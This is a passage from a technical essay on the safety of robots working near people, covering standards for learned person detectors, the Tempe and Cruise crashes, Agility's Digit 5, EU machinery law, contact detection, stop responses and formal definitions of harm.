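IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 specification, covers safety sensors that lack a suitable product standard. A manufacturer following it states what the sensor can detect and in which conditions, and shows how dependably it does so. This suits a learned detector better, but the manufacturer still has the difficult task of describing the range of people, clothes and postures and collecting enough evidence for all of them.

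ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on artificial intelligence in safety systems, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies uses of AI by how much they affect safety. A network whose output triggers the protective stop is in the most demanding category. A learned policy whose motions an independent safety function can override affects safety less, so it needs less evidence. Replacing a scanner with a learned person detector therefore makes the safety function itself depend on a neural network, which needs more evidence than the policy does.

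A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation. Agility Robotics, a humanoid robot maker, is contributing to it, and its paper *Built for the Real World* describes two principles the company wants the specification to address. The first is that developers should measure how well a safety network performs and identify why it fails. The second is that they should monitor the network after installation, because conditions may change in unexpected ways.

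Until such rules exist, buyers should be careful with the phrase "performance level d" when it describes a learned detector. It could mean a very reliable computer running a network that misses 1 person in 100. At ten encounters an hour, that network would miss somebody every ten hours on average, without any component failing. Bricher and Müller propose using measured detection failures to estimate reliability figures for ISO 13849-1, such as the average time to a dangerous failure. This would at least count misses, but engineers cannot convert a failure rate per frame into a rate per hour until they know how strongly the frames are correlated.

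### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A person can go unrecognised even when the sensors work. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the event in its 2019 report.

The car's sensors registered the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 m away, travelling at about 19 m/s, and hard braking would have stopped it in less than 30 m. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

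The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. It did not brake for the next second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at a phone.

A rule that treated every unidentified object as a person would have slowed the car several seconds earlier. Designers of road vehicles do not use such a rule because it would also slow the car for many harmless objects. The case for caution is stronger for a stockroom robot, because a needless stop wastes a few seconds, whereas a car that brakes hard for nothing may cause a crash behind it.

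### Digit 5

Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a two-legged robot for factories and warehouses, on 15 September 2026. It is about 1.8 m tall, weighs 129 kg and can lift 23 kg. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), earlier models had to work behind physical barriers, while Digit 5 is meant to work near people without them. The company's chief business officer argues that customers cannot put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own walled area of 10 by 20 (presumably feet). Those areas would total about 2,800 m².

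Agility aims for what it calls "cooperative safety", in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. This is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to working in contact with people. In *Agility Launches Digit 5*, Koetsier (2026) describes three layers: sensors and AI software that detect people, lights and sounds that announce the robot's movements, and an independent safety controller.

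Agility developed its separate safety controller in stages. The third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot could fall over if the two lost communication. Later it put the controller on board, where it can step in when the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that this controller has safety functions at performance level d. The controller can also bring the robot to a controlled stop before cutting the power. Agility still didn't consider this enough to guarantee people's safety, so it kept the barriers.

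Digit 5 adds person detection. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, quotes Agility's statement that the robot responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the company's promotional video, it drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief says the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. A range of responses makes sense for a machine that has to balance, because even when standing still it can topple if someone bumps into it or its power fails.

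The separate controller protects people from faults in the main software, but it can respond to a person only if the detector reports one. If the detector misses somebody, the controller gets the same input as it would in an empty aisle. Agility's account of its safety work doesn't give the detector's miss rate, so outsiders cannot compare that rate with any target.

The company's operating record does not provide the missing evidence. Claims Journal reports that the company's robots have run for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, about 2% of the three million hours needed to demonstrate performance level d by testing. The robots also worked behind barriers. Those hours are useful for assessing falls and breakdowns, but not much use for judging whether the new model will detect a person standing next to it.

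### Cameras in the building

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics supplies computers and software for safety systems, and Agility is its first user. Agility's Digit 5 runs its person detection on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer. According to NVIDIA, one section of the computer's chip has its own power supply and clock and is separate from the part that runs the AI models. The chip also has thousands of mechanisms for finding hardware faults. These features make it less likely that the detector will stop working unnoticed, but they cannot detect when a working detector has missed someone.

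Halos also includes a design for cameras mounted in the building. It could help with blind corners and hidden workers because it does not depend on the robot's own viewpoint:

1. A perception program finds people and vehicles in the camera images, tracks them, and reports events such as somebody entering a marked area.
2. A monitor looks for conditions that make the program unreliable, such as a blocked camera, steam or failing lights.
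3. Another program combines reports from several cameras, passes on those with high confidence and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A decision program on the separate section of the chip stops the robot, changes its speed, or temporarily switches off some of its onboard safety limits.

The last option, muting the onboard protection, saves time. NVIDIA gives the example of a driverless forklift loading a trailer, where the onboard sensors may mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles and make the forklift move very slowly. If the cameras detect no workers in the loading area while the forklift is inside the trailer, the system mutes the onboard protection. It switches the protection back on when a worker enters the area or the monitor reports a problem.

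Muting makes the cameras' errors much more serious. Suppose the cameras miss 1 worker in 10,000 and the onboard scanner misses 1 in a million. If the cameras could only trigger extra stops, a worker would be in danger only when both systems missed them. While the scanner is muted, the worker depends on the cameras alone, and the risk of a miss is 100 times higher than with the scanner alone. The confidence threshold in step 3 therefore needs care, because a doubtful report of a person should end the muting instead of being discarded. A late report should also end the muting.

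The monitor in step 2 can catch only some of the possible errors. It can detect that a lamp has gone out, but nothing in an ordinary, well-lit image of plastic sheeting would trigger an alarm, even if a worker is underneath.

A ceiling camera could still protect that worker if it recorded them crawling under the sheeting, but designers have to choose how long the tracking program keeps counting someone as present after they go out of view. If the period is too short, the robot may hit a worker who is still there. If it is too long, the robot keeps avoiding an empty heap after the worker has left by a route the camera does not cover.

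Agility has also turned to sensing from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a partnership with FORT Robotics that adds systems to give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide, and a handheld device for stopping a robot.

#### Announcements and certificates

Companies have announced more than outside bodies have certified, so the table separates announcements from certifications. It draws on the plans NVIDIA (2026) published in June and Agility's later announcements.

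| Item | Completed | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's inspection laboratory | The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited it | Its clients still need final certification from another organisation |
| Halos Core, the basic safety software | NVIDIA describes it as certified to car safety standards | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the robotics platform for readiness for certification |
| Trailer loading with building cameras | TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept | Certification of a finished installation |
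| Digit 5's person detection | No certificate announced | Inspection by NVIDIA's laboratory, then certification by a third party |

An inspected concept is weaker evidence than a certified product, because inspectors can approve a sound plan before anyone has measured how often the cameras miss people. The laboratory also inspects products built on its owner's platform, which makes the later outside certification more important. Agility plans early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and general availability near the end of that year, so it still has time to get that certification.

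### What European law requires

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. IBF Solutions notes that a correction moved the date from 14 January. The regulation expressly includes software among safety components and also lists "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

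Manufacturers of many machines may assess their own products, but according to the European Parliament, a third party must assess products in six categories. One category is safety components that learn. Another is machinery with a learning safety system built in, so the requirement can apply to a robot even if its maker does not sell the person detector separately.

The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. On a narrow reading, a fixed network does not evolve, so its maker might avoid compulsory outside assessment. Cristal Standards (2025) argues for a broader reading, in which the evolution takes place during training and shows during operation. The broad reading fits the safety concern better, since a fixed network can miss people too. But the broad reading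 is a commentator's opinion, and manufacturers need an official answer.

For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation requires that:

- the machine does not act beyond its defined task and movement space;
- it can record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for one year;
- somebody can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The machine must not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while learning. It must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. These rules would help investigators find out why a robot failed to stop. They do not set a maximum miss rate, so the assessor and the manufacturer still have to decide what evidence is enough.

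More detailed rules for AI are due by 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, requires the European Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation by that date. Manufacturers would otherwise have faced technical requirements under both laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French occupational risk organisation, lists vision systems that detect humans as an example of the products affected.

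Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery rules those standards cover. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, so Digit 5 could reach European warehouses after the Machinery Regulation takes effect but more than a year before the deadline for its detailed AI requirements.

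## Detecting contact and choosing a safe response

A robot that fails to detect a worker before hitting them may still detect the collision. For an arm without cameras, or one reaching into a heap of plastic sheeting, touch may be the only sign that anything is there. The robot then has a few hundredths of a second to respond, usually without information about whether it hit a person or how that person is positioned.

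### Inferring contact from the joints

Many arms measure the torque at each joint or estimate it from motor currents. Software can then compare how the arm moves with how its motors should have made it move. The usual method is the momentum observer. It starts from the arm's momentum,

p = M(q)q̇

where q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for the joint speeds and M for the arm's inertia in its current pose. It then computes a residual for each joint:

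r = K [p − p₀ − ∫(τ − β + r) dt]

p₀ is the initial momentum, τ is the motor torque, and β covers gravity, friction and the effects of the arm's changing shape. The integral gives the momentum the arm should have gained. If the arm has gained less, something is holding it back, and r estimates the obstacle's torque. In free motion r stays near zero, and the software registers a collision when r passes a threshold. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) explains that using momentum avoids the need for joint accelerations, which are hard to measure cleanly.

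The constant K determines how quickly r follows the real torque. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues, 2023) uses a K of 1/(50 ms) and a threshold of 10 N. With these settings, a sudden steady push of 50 N crosses the threshold after about 11 ms, a push of 20 N after 35 ms, and a push of 11 N after 120 ms, while a push below 10 N never crosses it. A lower threshold would detect lighter contacts, but errors in the model of friction or inertia would cause more false stops.

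The residual r also shows roughly where the contact occurred. According to *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018), a collision affects the joints between the base and the point of contact, while r stays near zero for the joints beyond it. Finding the exact point is harder. A two-joint leg moving in a plane gives two torque readings, but the contact has three unknowns: its position and the two components of its force.

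Harmful contact is also harder to detect when a robot handles goods, because the observer responds to the forces the task requires as well. If the stockroom arm picks up a 2 kg box that its model doesn't include, the box pulls down with about 20 N, twice Mohammad and colleagues' threshold. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022), which runs an observer alongside a learned policy, notes that a force sensor at the gripper can usually measure the expected part of the force. The software can then subtract it. But if the gripper itself is pressing on a worker, the software treats that force as part of the task too.

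### Sensor skin

A skin of pressure sensors detects contact at the robot's surface and needs no model of the arm. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, tested AIRSKIN, a commercial cover made of airtight pads that costs €9,000 to €16,000 per robot. Pressing on a pad raises the air pressure inside, and a small rise stops the robot. This took about 2 N of force at the point they tested and up to 8 N in the area around it. A leak also stops the robot, so a punctured pad causes a false stop instead of a missed contact.

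Skin can also be faster. In *ReflexArc*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a Unitree G1 humanoid with fabric patches that take 300 readings a second. The software looks for a compact group of sensors that respond at once, since vibration from the robot's own movement spreads more widely. It identifies a contact within 5 ms, and the motors start pulling the struck part away within 10 ms. Sending the signal through the robot's learned policy, which runs 50 times a second, could add up to 20 ms.

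Wang and colleagues tested whether an extra 20 ms of delay matters by having the robot swing an arm down onto a box. The delay raised the first force peak from 14 to 22 N and more than doubled the impulse, which is the force added up over the contact.

The spring model behind the contact limits gives an idea of how much time there is. In that model the force peaks after

t = (π/2)√(μ/k)

where μ is the reduced mass and k the stiffness of the tissue. For the stockroom arm, with its effective mass of 12 kg, the peak comes after about 30 ms for a chest that is free to recoil, 20 ms for a hand against a shelf and 7 ms for a skull. An observer that takes 40 ms is too late to soften the first blow in any of these cases. Skin that moves the motors within 10 ms might soften the blow to the chest or hand, but not to the skull.

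In Svarny and colleagues' 2,250 collision tests, AIRSKIN pads lowered the peak force by 40% or more when the struck object could move away. The reduction was the same whether the sensors inside the pads were on or off, so it came from the padding. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes AIRSKIN, which makes their finding that the sensors added nothing here more credible. Contact detection mainly limits what happens after the first impact, so the designer still has to set the arm's speed as if there were no detection.

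Skin also protects only where it is fitted. Wang and colleagues covered the parts that collide most often, such as the elbows, knees and chest, and left the rest of the robot bare.

### A person or a shelf

Neither method identifies what the robot has touched. A 20 N force at a given point and in a given direction produces the same joint torques whether it comes from a shelf or a shoulder, and on a pad it triggers the same stop. The force may develop differently against a shoulder, which is softer and gives way.

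*Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to identify what a robot arm has hit, using the arm's joint torques and its deviations from its planned motion. The arm, a Franka Panda, bumped into a dummy human arm, a PVC tube and aluminium profiles. In live tests, the network classified 82 of 90 contacts correctly. It recognised all 30 contacts with the dummy and mistook two of the other 60 for contact with a person.

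The 30 successes out of 30 are encouraging but compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%. The test used the same motions as the training, and every object was fixed in place. Hehli and colleagues warn that methods which treat anything soft as human may misclassify the harder parts of the body. Testing on a dummy forearm gives little evidence of how well their own network would recognise a shin or a safety helmet.

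Timing is the greater obstacle. The tested version combines 15 predictions, which takes about 232 ms. At 0.58 m/s, the stockroom arm would travel 13 cm in that time if nothing stopped it. The robot therefore has to make its first response before the classification is ready, though the classification can help it decide whether to resume work.

Additional sensors might speed this up. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes a humanoid, Gene.01, whose skin also measures temperature and proximity. Temperature would help distinguish a bare hand from a shelf, though a thick coat or glove would hide body heat from the skin, as clothing does from a thermal camera.

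A robot can also respond to the force of a contact without identifying what it hit. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) compares an arm that stops at every contact with one that carries on if the estimated force is acceptable. The acceptable force depends on whether the contact could trap somebody, which the method infers from where the collision happens. With no cage around the robot, for example, it classes a collision as able to trap somebody only if the arm is moving towards the surface it is mounted on. That rule may suit an arm on a table in an open hall, but a mobile arm in a stockroom could also trap somebody against shelves, walls or the floor.

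### Robot lawnmowers

Robot lawnmowers have long relied on contact to detect obstacles. Rasmussen and colleagues ran 18 models into dead hedgehogs for *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), and found that the mowers generally had to touch an animal to detect it. Some models left the bodies undamaged, while others cut them badly. None detected young hedgehogs weighing less than 200 g, presumably because such light bodies offer too little resistance to trigger the sensor.

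Mower blades that pivot on impact and plates that shield the blades from below were associated with less damage. Contact sensing was therefore adequate only where the first touch was harmless, and that depended more on the mower's design than on its sensing.

The safety standard for robot mowers also uses a model of a child's foot as a test body. Like the black cylinder for laser scanners, the model represents only some of the cases that matter. A standing child's foot is upright and bears weight, so it pushes back against the mower's housing. But the housing might pass over a toddler's hand lying flat on the grass.

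### When stopping is not safe

After detecting contact, a robot needs a safe state, a condition it can enter when something goes wrong and remain in without endangering anyone. For most machines this is a standstill. The safety filters described earlier also treat a standstill as safe, and their guarantees depend on its being so.

There are three standard ways to stop, which Svarny and colleagues describe as follows:

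- A category 0 stop removes power immediately, and each joint brakes as fast as it can.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the robot to a standstill under control, and the power goes off afterwards.
- A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on and the safety system checks that the robot does not move.

#### A trapped person

A robot arm can keep pressing on something after it has stopped. Svarny and colleagues found that the type of stop that reduced the peak impact force more also left the arm clamping the object. When the skin triggered a UR10e arm's emergency stop, which is a form of category 1 stop, the peak force against a fixed object was on average 56% lower than without skin. The arm then stayed in place and kept pressing, though with less than the 140 N allowed for clamping a hand. With a category 2 stop, the peak force fell by only 10%, but the arm bounced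 back and released the object.

Whether the person could move mattered more than the robot's weight. A KUKA iiwa arm exceeded the clamping limit even with a pad. A much heavier industrial arm, at about 255 kg, kept pushing after it stopped, and in one direction it exceeded 500 N at speeds above 0.3 m/s. When the object could move away, the same arm stayed below the 280 N impact limit even without padding.

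Cutting the power can also make it harder to free a trapped person, because the brakes lock the joints. A worker pinned to the floor by the stockroom arm would then need someone else to release the brakes.

#### A load overhead

Suppose the arm is holding its 2 kg load half a metre above a worker's head when a fault triggers a stop. If cutting the power also opens the gripper, the load lands with almost 10 J of energy, while the force limit for the skull corresponds to about 0.06 J. The robot should therefore keep its grip in this case, but an arm that is pressing on somebody should release them. A gripper that stays closed without power prevents the drop but does not free a person the arm is pressing on.

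#### A robot that has to balance

A balancing robot cannot stand still safely without power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting the power to a humanoid can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that triggered the stop. If the 129 kg Digit 5 has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 J, roughly 700 times the energy the contact limits allow for a blow to the chest. The robot is about 1.8 m tall, so it could land on anyone within that distance.

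Engineers normally design machines so that a broken wire or lost signal cuts the power, because the most common faults then leave the machine in a safe state. A balancing robot falls when it loses power, so with this design the same faults would make it fall.

### Yielding, retreating and sitting down

A robot has several alternatives to holding still. It can yield, using its motors only to support the arm's own weight so that a person can push the arm away. It can also retreat from the contact. A balancing robot can lower itself into a stable posture.

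Mohammad and colleagues compared yielding and retreating on a parallel robot, in which several linked arms carry one platform. After a collision with a fixed obstacle, yielding ended the contact in 34 ms and retreating ended it in 74 ms. But when the robot had clamped an object between its links, yielding did not release the object, probably because of resistance in the motors. Retreating 5 cm along the estimated direction of the force released it in less than 110 ms.

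They also trained a network to tell a collision from clamping so that the robot could open the links around a trapped object. The network correctly identified 80% of the clamping cases. The simple retreat was faster and did not need the network. As a safeguard against a wrong choice, the robot switched to yielding if the force kept rising, although yielding had failed to free a clamped object.

To retreat from a contact, a robot must know the direction of the push and have free space to move into. The wheeled robot in *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) moves half a metre away when something bumps into it. In a narrow aisle, that could drive it into a second person. The robot also tips over if it accelerates too quickly, which limits how fast it can retreat.

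Retracing the last part of the path is often a better choice for an arm, because that space was empty a moment ago and the robot doesn't need to estimate where the person it touched is. Someone else may have stepped into the space since, however. Retracing also suits a learned policy, because the software can record the joint positions as the arm moves and replay them in reverse, even though nobody planned the path.

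| Response | Information needed about people | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Whether the contact could trap someone | The arm keeps pressing |
| Yielding | Whether the person is able to push the arm away | A trapped person stays trapped, or the arm sinks under an unexpectedly heavy load |
| Retreating | The direction of the contact, and whether anyone is in the space behind | The robot hits someone else |
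| Sitting or kneeling | Whether anyone is beside or beneath the robot | The robot comes down on them |

Tangermann describes Digit 5 sitting down. This response works best while the person is still some distance away. If the robot has already bumped into somebody, its knees or hips may come down on their feet.

#### A policy that undoes the response

A learned policy can work against a protective response. Wang and colleagues point out that designers train humanoid policies to follow a reference motion and correct disturbances, so when a reflex pulls an arm away from contact, the policy treats the movement as an error and pushes the arm back. The reflex cannot switch the policy off, because the policy keeps the robot upright.

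Their solution hides the reflex from the policy. The software subtracts the reflex movement from the joint positions the policy receives and adds it back to the commands the policy sends. During training, an extra score rewards the policy for acting as it would without the reflex. Without this solution, the struck part stayed an average of 6.7 cm away from the contact instead of 11.1 cm, and the impulse over the first 100 ms was 23% higher.

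The complete system kept the robot upright in 99% of trials, but in 59% it touched the same obstacle again, so a person in the obstacle's place would have been hit a second time.

Designers sometimes want a robot to keep going after contact instead of moving away. When a sensor patch on the foot detects an obstacle, the same robot can lift the foot and step over a threshold or onto a stair without using vision. The robot cannot tell by touch alone whether it has hit a stair or the leg of a worker lying on the floor, so it might try to step onto the worker.

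### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A road accident shows what can happen when a machine chooses its response without detecting the person. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

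| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.8 s before | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking at once would have avoided her |
| 0.3 s before | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 8.3 m/s, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.2 s after | A front wheel runs over her |
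| 1.8 s after | The car stops, then starts to pull over about 0.05 s later |
| 3.8 s after | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s after | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s after | The car comes to rest with a rear wheel on her leg |

The car dragged her about 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s. She survived with severe injuries.

The car's fallback was to pull over and reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Leaving the traffic lane makes sense after a light knock from the side, but it was far worse than standing still when a person was under the car. Koopman notes that a minimal risk condition does not guarantee minimal risk in every situation.

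The misjudgement came partly from a blind spot close to the bumper, where the car's body blocked its laser sensors, so they supplied little information about where the pedestrian had gone. But the software also discarded available evidence. It had tracked her until just before the impact, and a side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so a performance level would not have captured the failure.

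Contact sensing limited the harm. The car responded to the wheel slip without recognising a person, and Koopman reports that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m. However, it still took about five seconds to stop after its wheels first spun. A robot can similarly stop when it meets unexpected resistance, even if it cannot identify the cause.

Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for their confirmation before moving. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make the car move off so quickly.

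A fallback is a motion that can injure someone, so it needs the same check as any other motion. The worst-case rule for hidden spaces would have required treating the space under the Cruise car as occupied after the collision until someone had established where the pedestrian was.

The right response also depends on the machine. Retracing its path usually helps an arm release a person, but reversing the Cruise car would have driven its wheel back over the woman trapped under it. The emergency services asked the operators to keep the car still until they could free her.

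### Controlled stops for balancing robots

For a humanoid, the nearest equivalent of an ordinary protective stop is a category 1 stop that ends in a stable posture. The robot slows down, plants its feet and lowers itself, and cuts power to its motors only once it can no longer topple. Digit's controlled stop is a category 1 stop, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), and Agility Robotics writes that the robot can also use it when it loses communication.

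A robot that keeps its power on while it sits down needs more time to stop safely, and therefore more distance from people. If it takes two seconds to sit down, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before it is stable, compared with about 0.5 m for an arm that stops in 0.3 s. Adding the 1.8 m within which a standing Digit 5 could fall gives 5 m, before any allowance for reaction time or measurement errors. A robot that keeps this distance can hardly work beside people in a stockroom aisle. A shorter distance requires evidence that the robot will not fall while sitting down, even if somebody bumps into it.

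The stop also relies on everything that keeps the robot balanced, including its battery, motors and control software. A category 0 stop needs hardly any of these. If the learned policy balances the robot, as in Wang and colleagues' robot, the safety function depends on the policy it is supposed to override. A separate, simpler controller for sitting down would reduce that dependence, but it would have to take over from any posture the policy might have reached.

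#### ISO 25785-1

BSI, the British standards body, points out that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. The other standards described earlier do not fully cover these robots in industrial workplaces either. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap.

A planned ISO standard covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs or wheels, with or without arms. The standard will set safety requirements for all significant hazards in intended use and in misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It excludes robots that people ride, wear or steer entirely by remote control, as well as robots used outside industry. A second part of the standard will cover the finished application.

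ISO's public summary does not give the requirements, such as how stable a robot must be or how it should behave in a fall. A study group of more than 60 people convened by the engineering body IEEE has asked for stability measures, test methods and rules for fall behaviour, according to The Robot Report. Buyers would need these to compare one robot's controlled stop with another's.

Whether to allow contact is likely to be disputed. In Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, argues that a humanoid is valuable because it can touch things, which a rule based only on distance would prevent. But allowing contact makes it more important to detect contact and choose the right response. Engineers from Agility and Boston Dynamics, which both build humanoids, help lead the US delegation. They have relevant experience and a commercial interest in the outcome.

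In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, which national bodies review before a wider vote. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version. Automation World wrote in July 2025 that the work would follow ISO's usual three-year timeline and was expected to finish within four years. That suggests completion in 2028 or 2029. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available earlier, near the end of 2027.

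## What the enforced limits leave out of the rule

A robot can stay within every limit described so far, with no part failing, and still injure somebody. An arm that pins a worker to the stockroom floor at 130 N may hurt them, even though the force is below the 140 N allowed for a clamped chest. A scanner that ignores the heap of plastic sheeting because the heap is on the map is working as designed, but the worker may still be hurt.

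### The specification gap

To define the specification gap exactly, let R be the set of all courses of events that a rule forbids. Let E be the set that the finished robot prevents when every part works as specified. The gap has two halves:

- events in R but not in E, which are injuries the constraint permits;
- events in E but not in R, which are harmless actions the robot refuses.

Three steps lead from R to E, and each can add to both halves.

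| Step | Example | Injury it permits | Harmless action it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the rule to a measurable limit | "Do not injure" becomes "press on a chest with at most 140 N" | Pinning a worker at 130 N for an hour | A hard push that hurts but does not injure |
| From the limit to a sensor condition | "Stay 1.2 m from people" becomes "stop if the scanner reports an unmapped object within 1.2 m" | Striking a worker under a mapped heap | Working next to a stray carton |
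| From the condition to what training or a filter enforces | "Stop for every such object" becomes "keep the average number of missed stops within a budget" | Any injury that fits the budget | Safe movements that the policy has learned to avoid |

A strict later step can make up for something an earlier step omitted. For example, the distance rule keeps the arm from pinning anyone the scanner detects, although nobody wrote it to prevent pinning. But no later step can restore a distinction that an earlier step discarded, such as the difference between a heap on the map and the worker under it.

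#### Faults and disobedience

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid, states each safety rule as a numerical condition, which removes the ambiguity of plain English. For example, if a person is less than 1.0 m away, the robot may use at most 30% of its speed. The depth camera that measures the distance is not safety-rated, so the robot must also stop whenever the camera disconnects.

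That stop deals with a sensor fault. If a shelf hides the person from a working camera, the rule leaves the robot free to move at full speed, which is a gap in the specification.

The humanoid that Wang and colleagues trained with a budget of zero still came too close to obstacles, so it broke a constraint that would have protected people. This is a different problem from a constraint that allows harm even when the policy obeys it. Tetteh and Fleming's example policy obeyed its constraint because its average stayed within budget, even though a few runs went far over it.

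If every sensor met its data sheet and the policy obeyed every constraint placed on it, any injury that could still happen would come from the gap between the rule and the enforced limits. Engineers can repair a faulty sensor or retrain a policy that violates its constraints, but to close the gap they have to change the constraints or what the robot can sense.

### What counts as harm

The first step is the hardest to check, because it depends on what "harm" means. The standards' definition, injury or damage to health, describes the state of somebody's body but leaves open what the robot must have done to bring it about and what would have happened otherwise. Three cases show why this matters:

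- A robot shoves a worker out of a forklift's path and bruises their shoulder.
- A robot stands still while the forklift hits the worker.
- A robot puts a kitchen knife in a toy basket, and an hour later a child reaches in and gets cut.

#### Comparison with a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as doing nothing. If U measures how well a person fares, the harm is

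h = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

where E averages over the uncertainty about the alternative. The maximum prevents a benefit in one case from cancelling a harm in another.

Their medical example shows the difference this makes. Suppose half of all patients recover untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are equal, but half of the patients the second treatment kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms none.

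In the forklift example, suppose a bruise counts as −1 and being run over as −100. The shove causes no harm, because the worker would otherwise have been run over. Standing still also causes no harm if it is the default, but it causes a harm of 99 if the default is to help. The designer's choice of default therefore determines whether the robot has a duty to rescue anyone.

To decide whether to move the knife, the robot has to predict how likely it is that someone will be cut. Suppose leaving the knife where it is scores 0, and moving it scores 1 if nobody is cut and −20 if a child is, which has a 1 in 50 chance of happening. The average score for moving it is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58, so a robot that maximises the average moves it. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a further penalty, λ times the expected harm. Compared with leaving the knife, the expected harm of moving it is 0.40, so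 with λ = 2 the score falls to −0.22 and the robot leaves the knife alone. Somebody still has to choose λ, just as somebody had to choose the penalty for a hard contact in training.

#### Causes and normal expectations

A simple comparison of outcomes with and without the robot can miss harm when something else would have injured the person anyway. Suppose the robot drops a box on a worker's foot, and a pallet truck would have crushed the same foot a second later. The worker is no worse off than without the robot, so the formula gives zero harm.

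Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), deal with this by asking what caused the injury. An action harms someone if it caused an outcome worse than both a default level of welfare and the outcome it displaced. Their test for causation may hold other facts fixed, including the fact that the pallet truck never reached the foot. Dropping the box then counts as the cause of the injury, and therefore as harm.

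A stricter notion of harm requires that the person would not have fared even worse under the alternative action. The shove harms the worker in the loose sense, because it caused a bruise, but not in the strict sense. Whether the robot that stands still harms the worker depends on the default level of welfare. Its inaction is harmful if the default is a healthy worker, but not if the default is whatever would happen with no robot around.

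#### The First Law as a planning constraint

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni tried to make part of it precise in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). They gave a planning program constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition that the program's own actions must not make false. Their examples concern software assistants, which must not, for instance, delete a file that has no backup on tape. A second constraint, restore(C), lets the program make C false if it makes C true again by the end of its plan.

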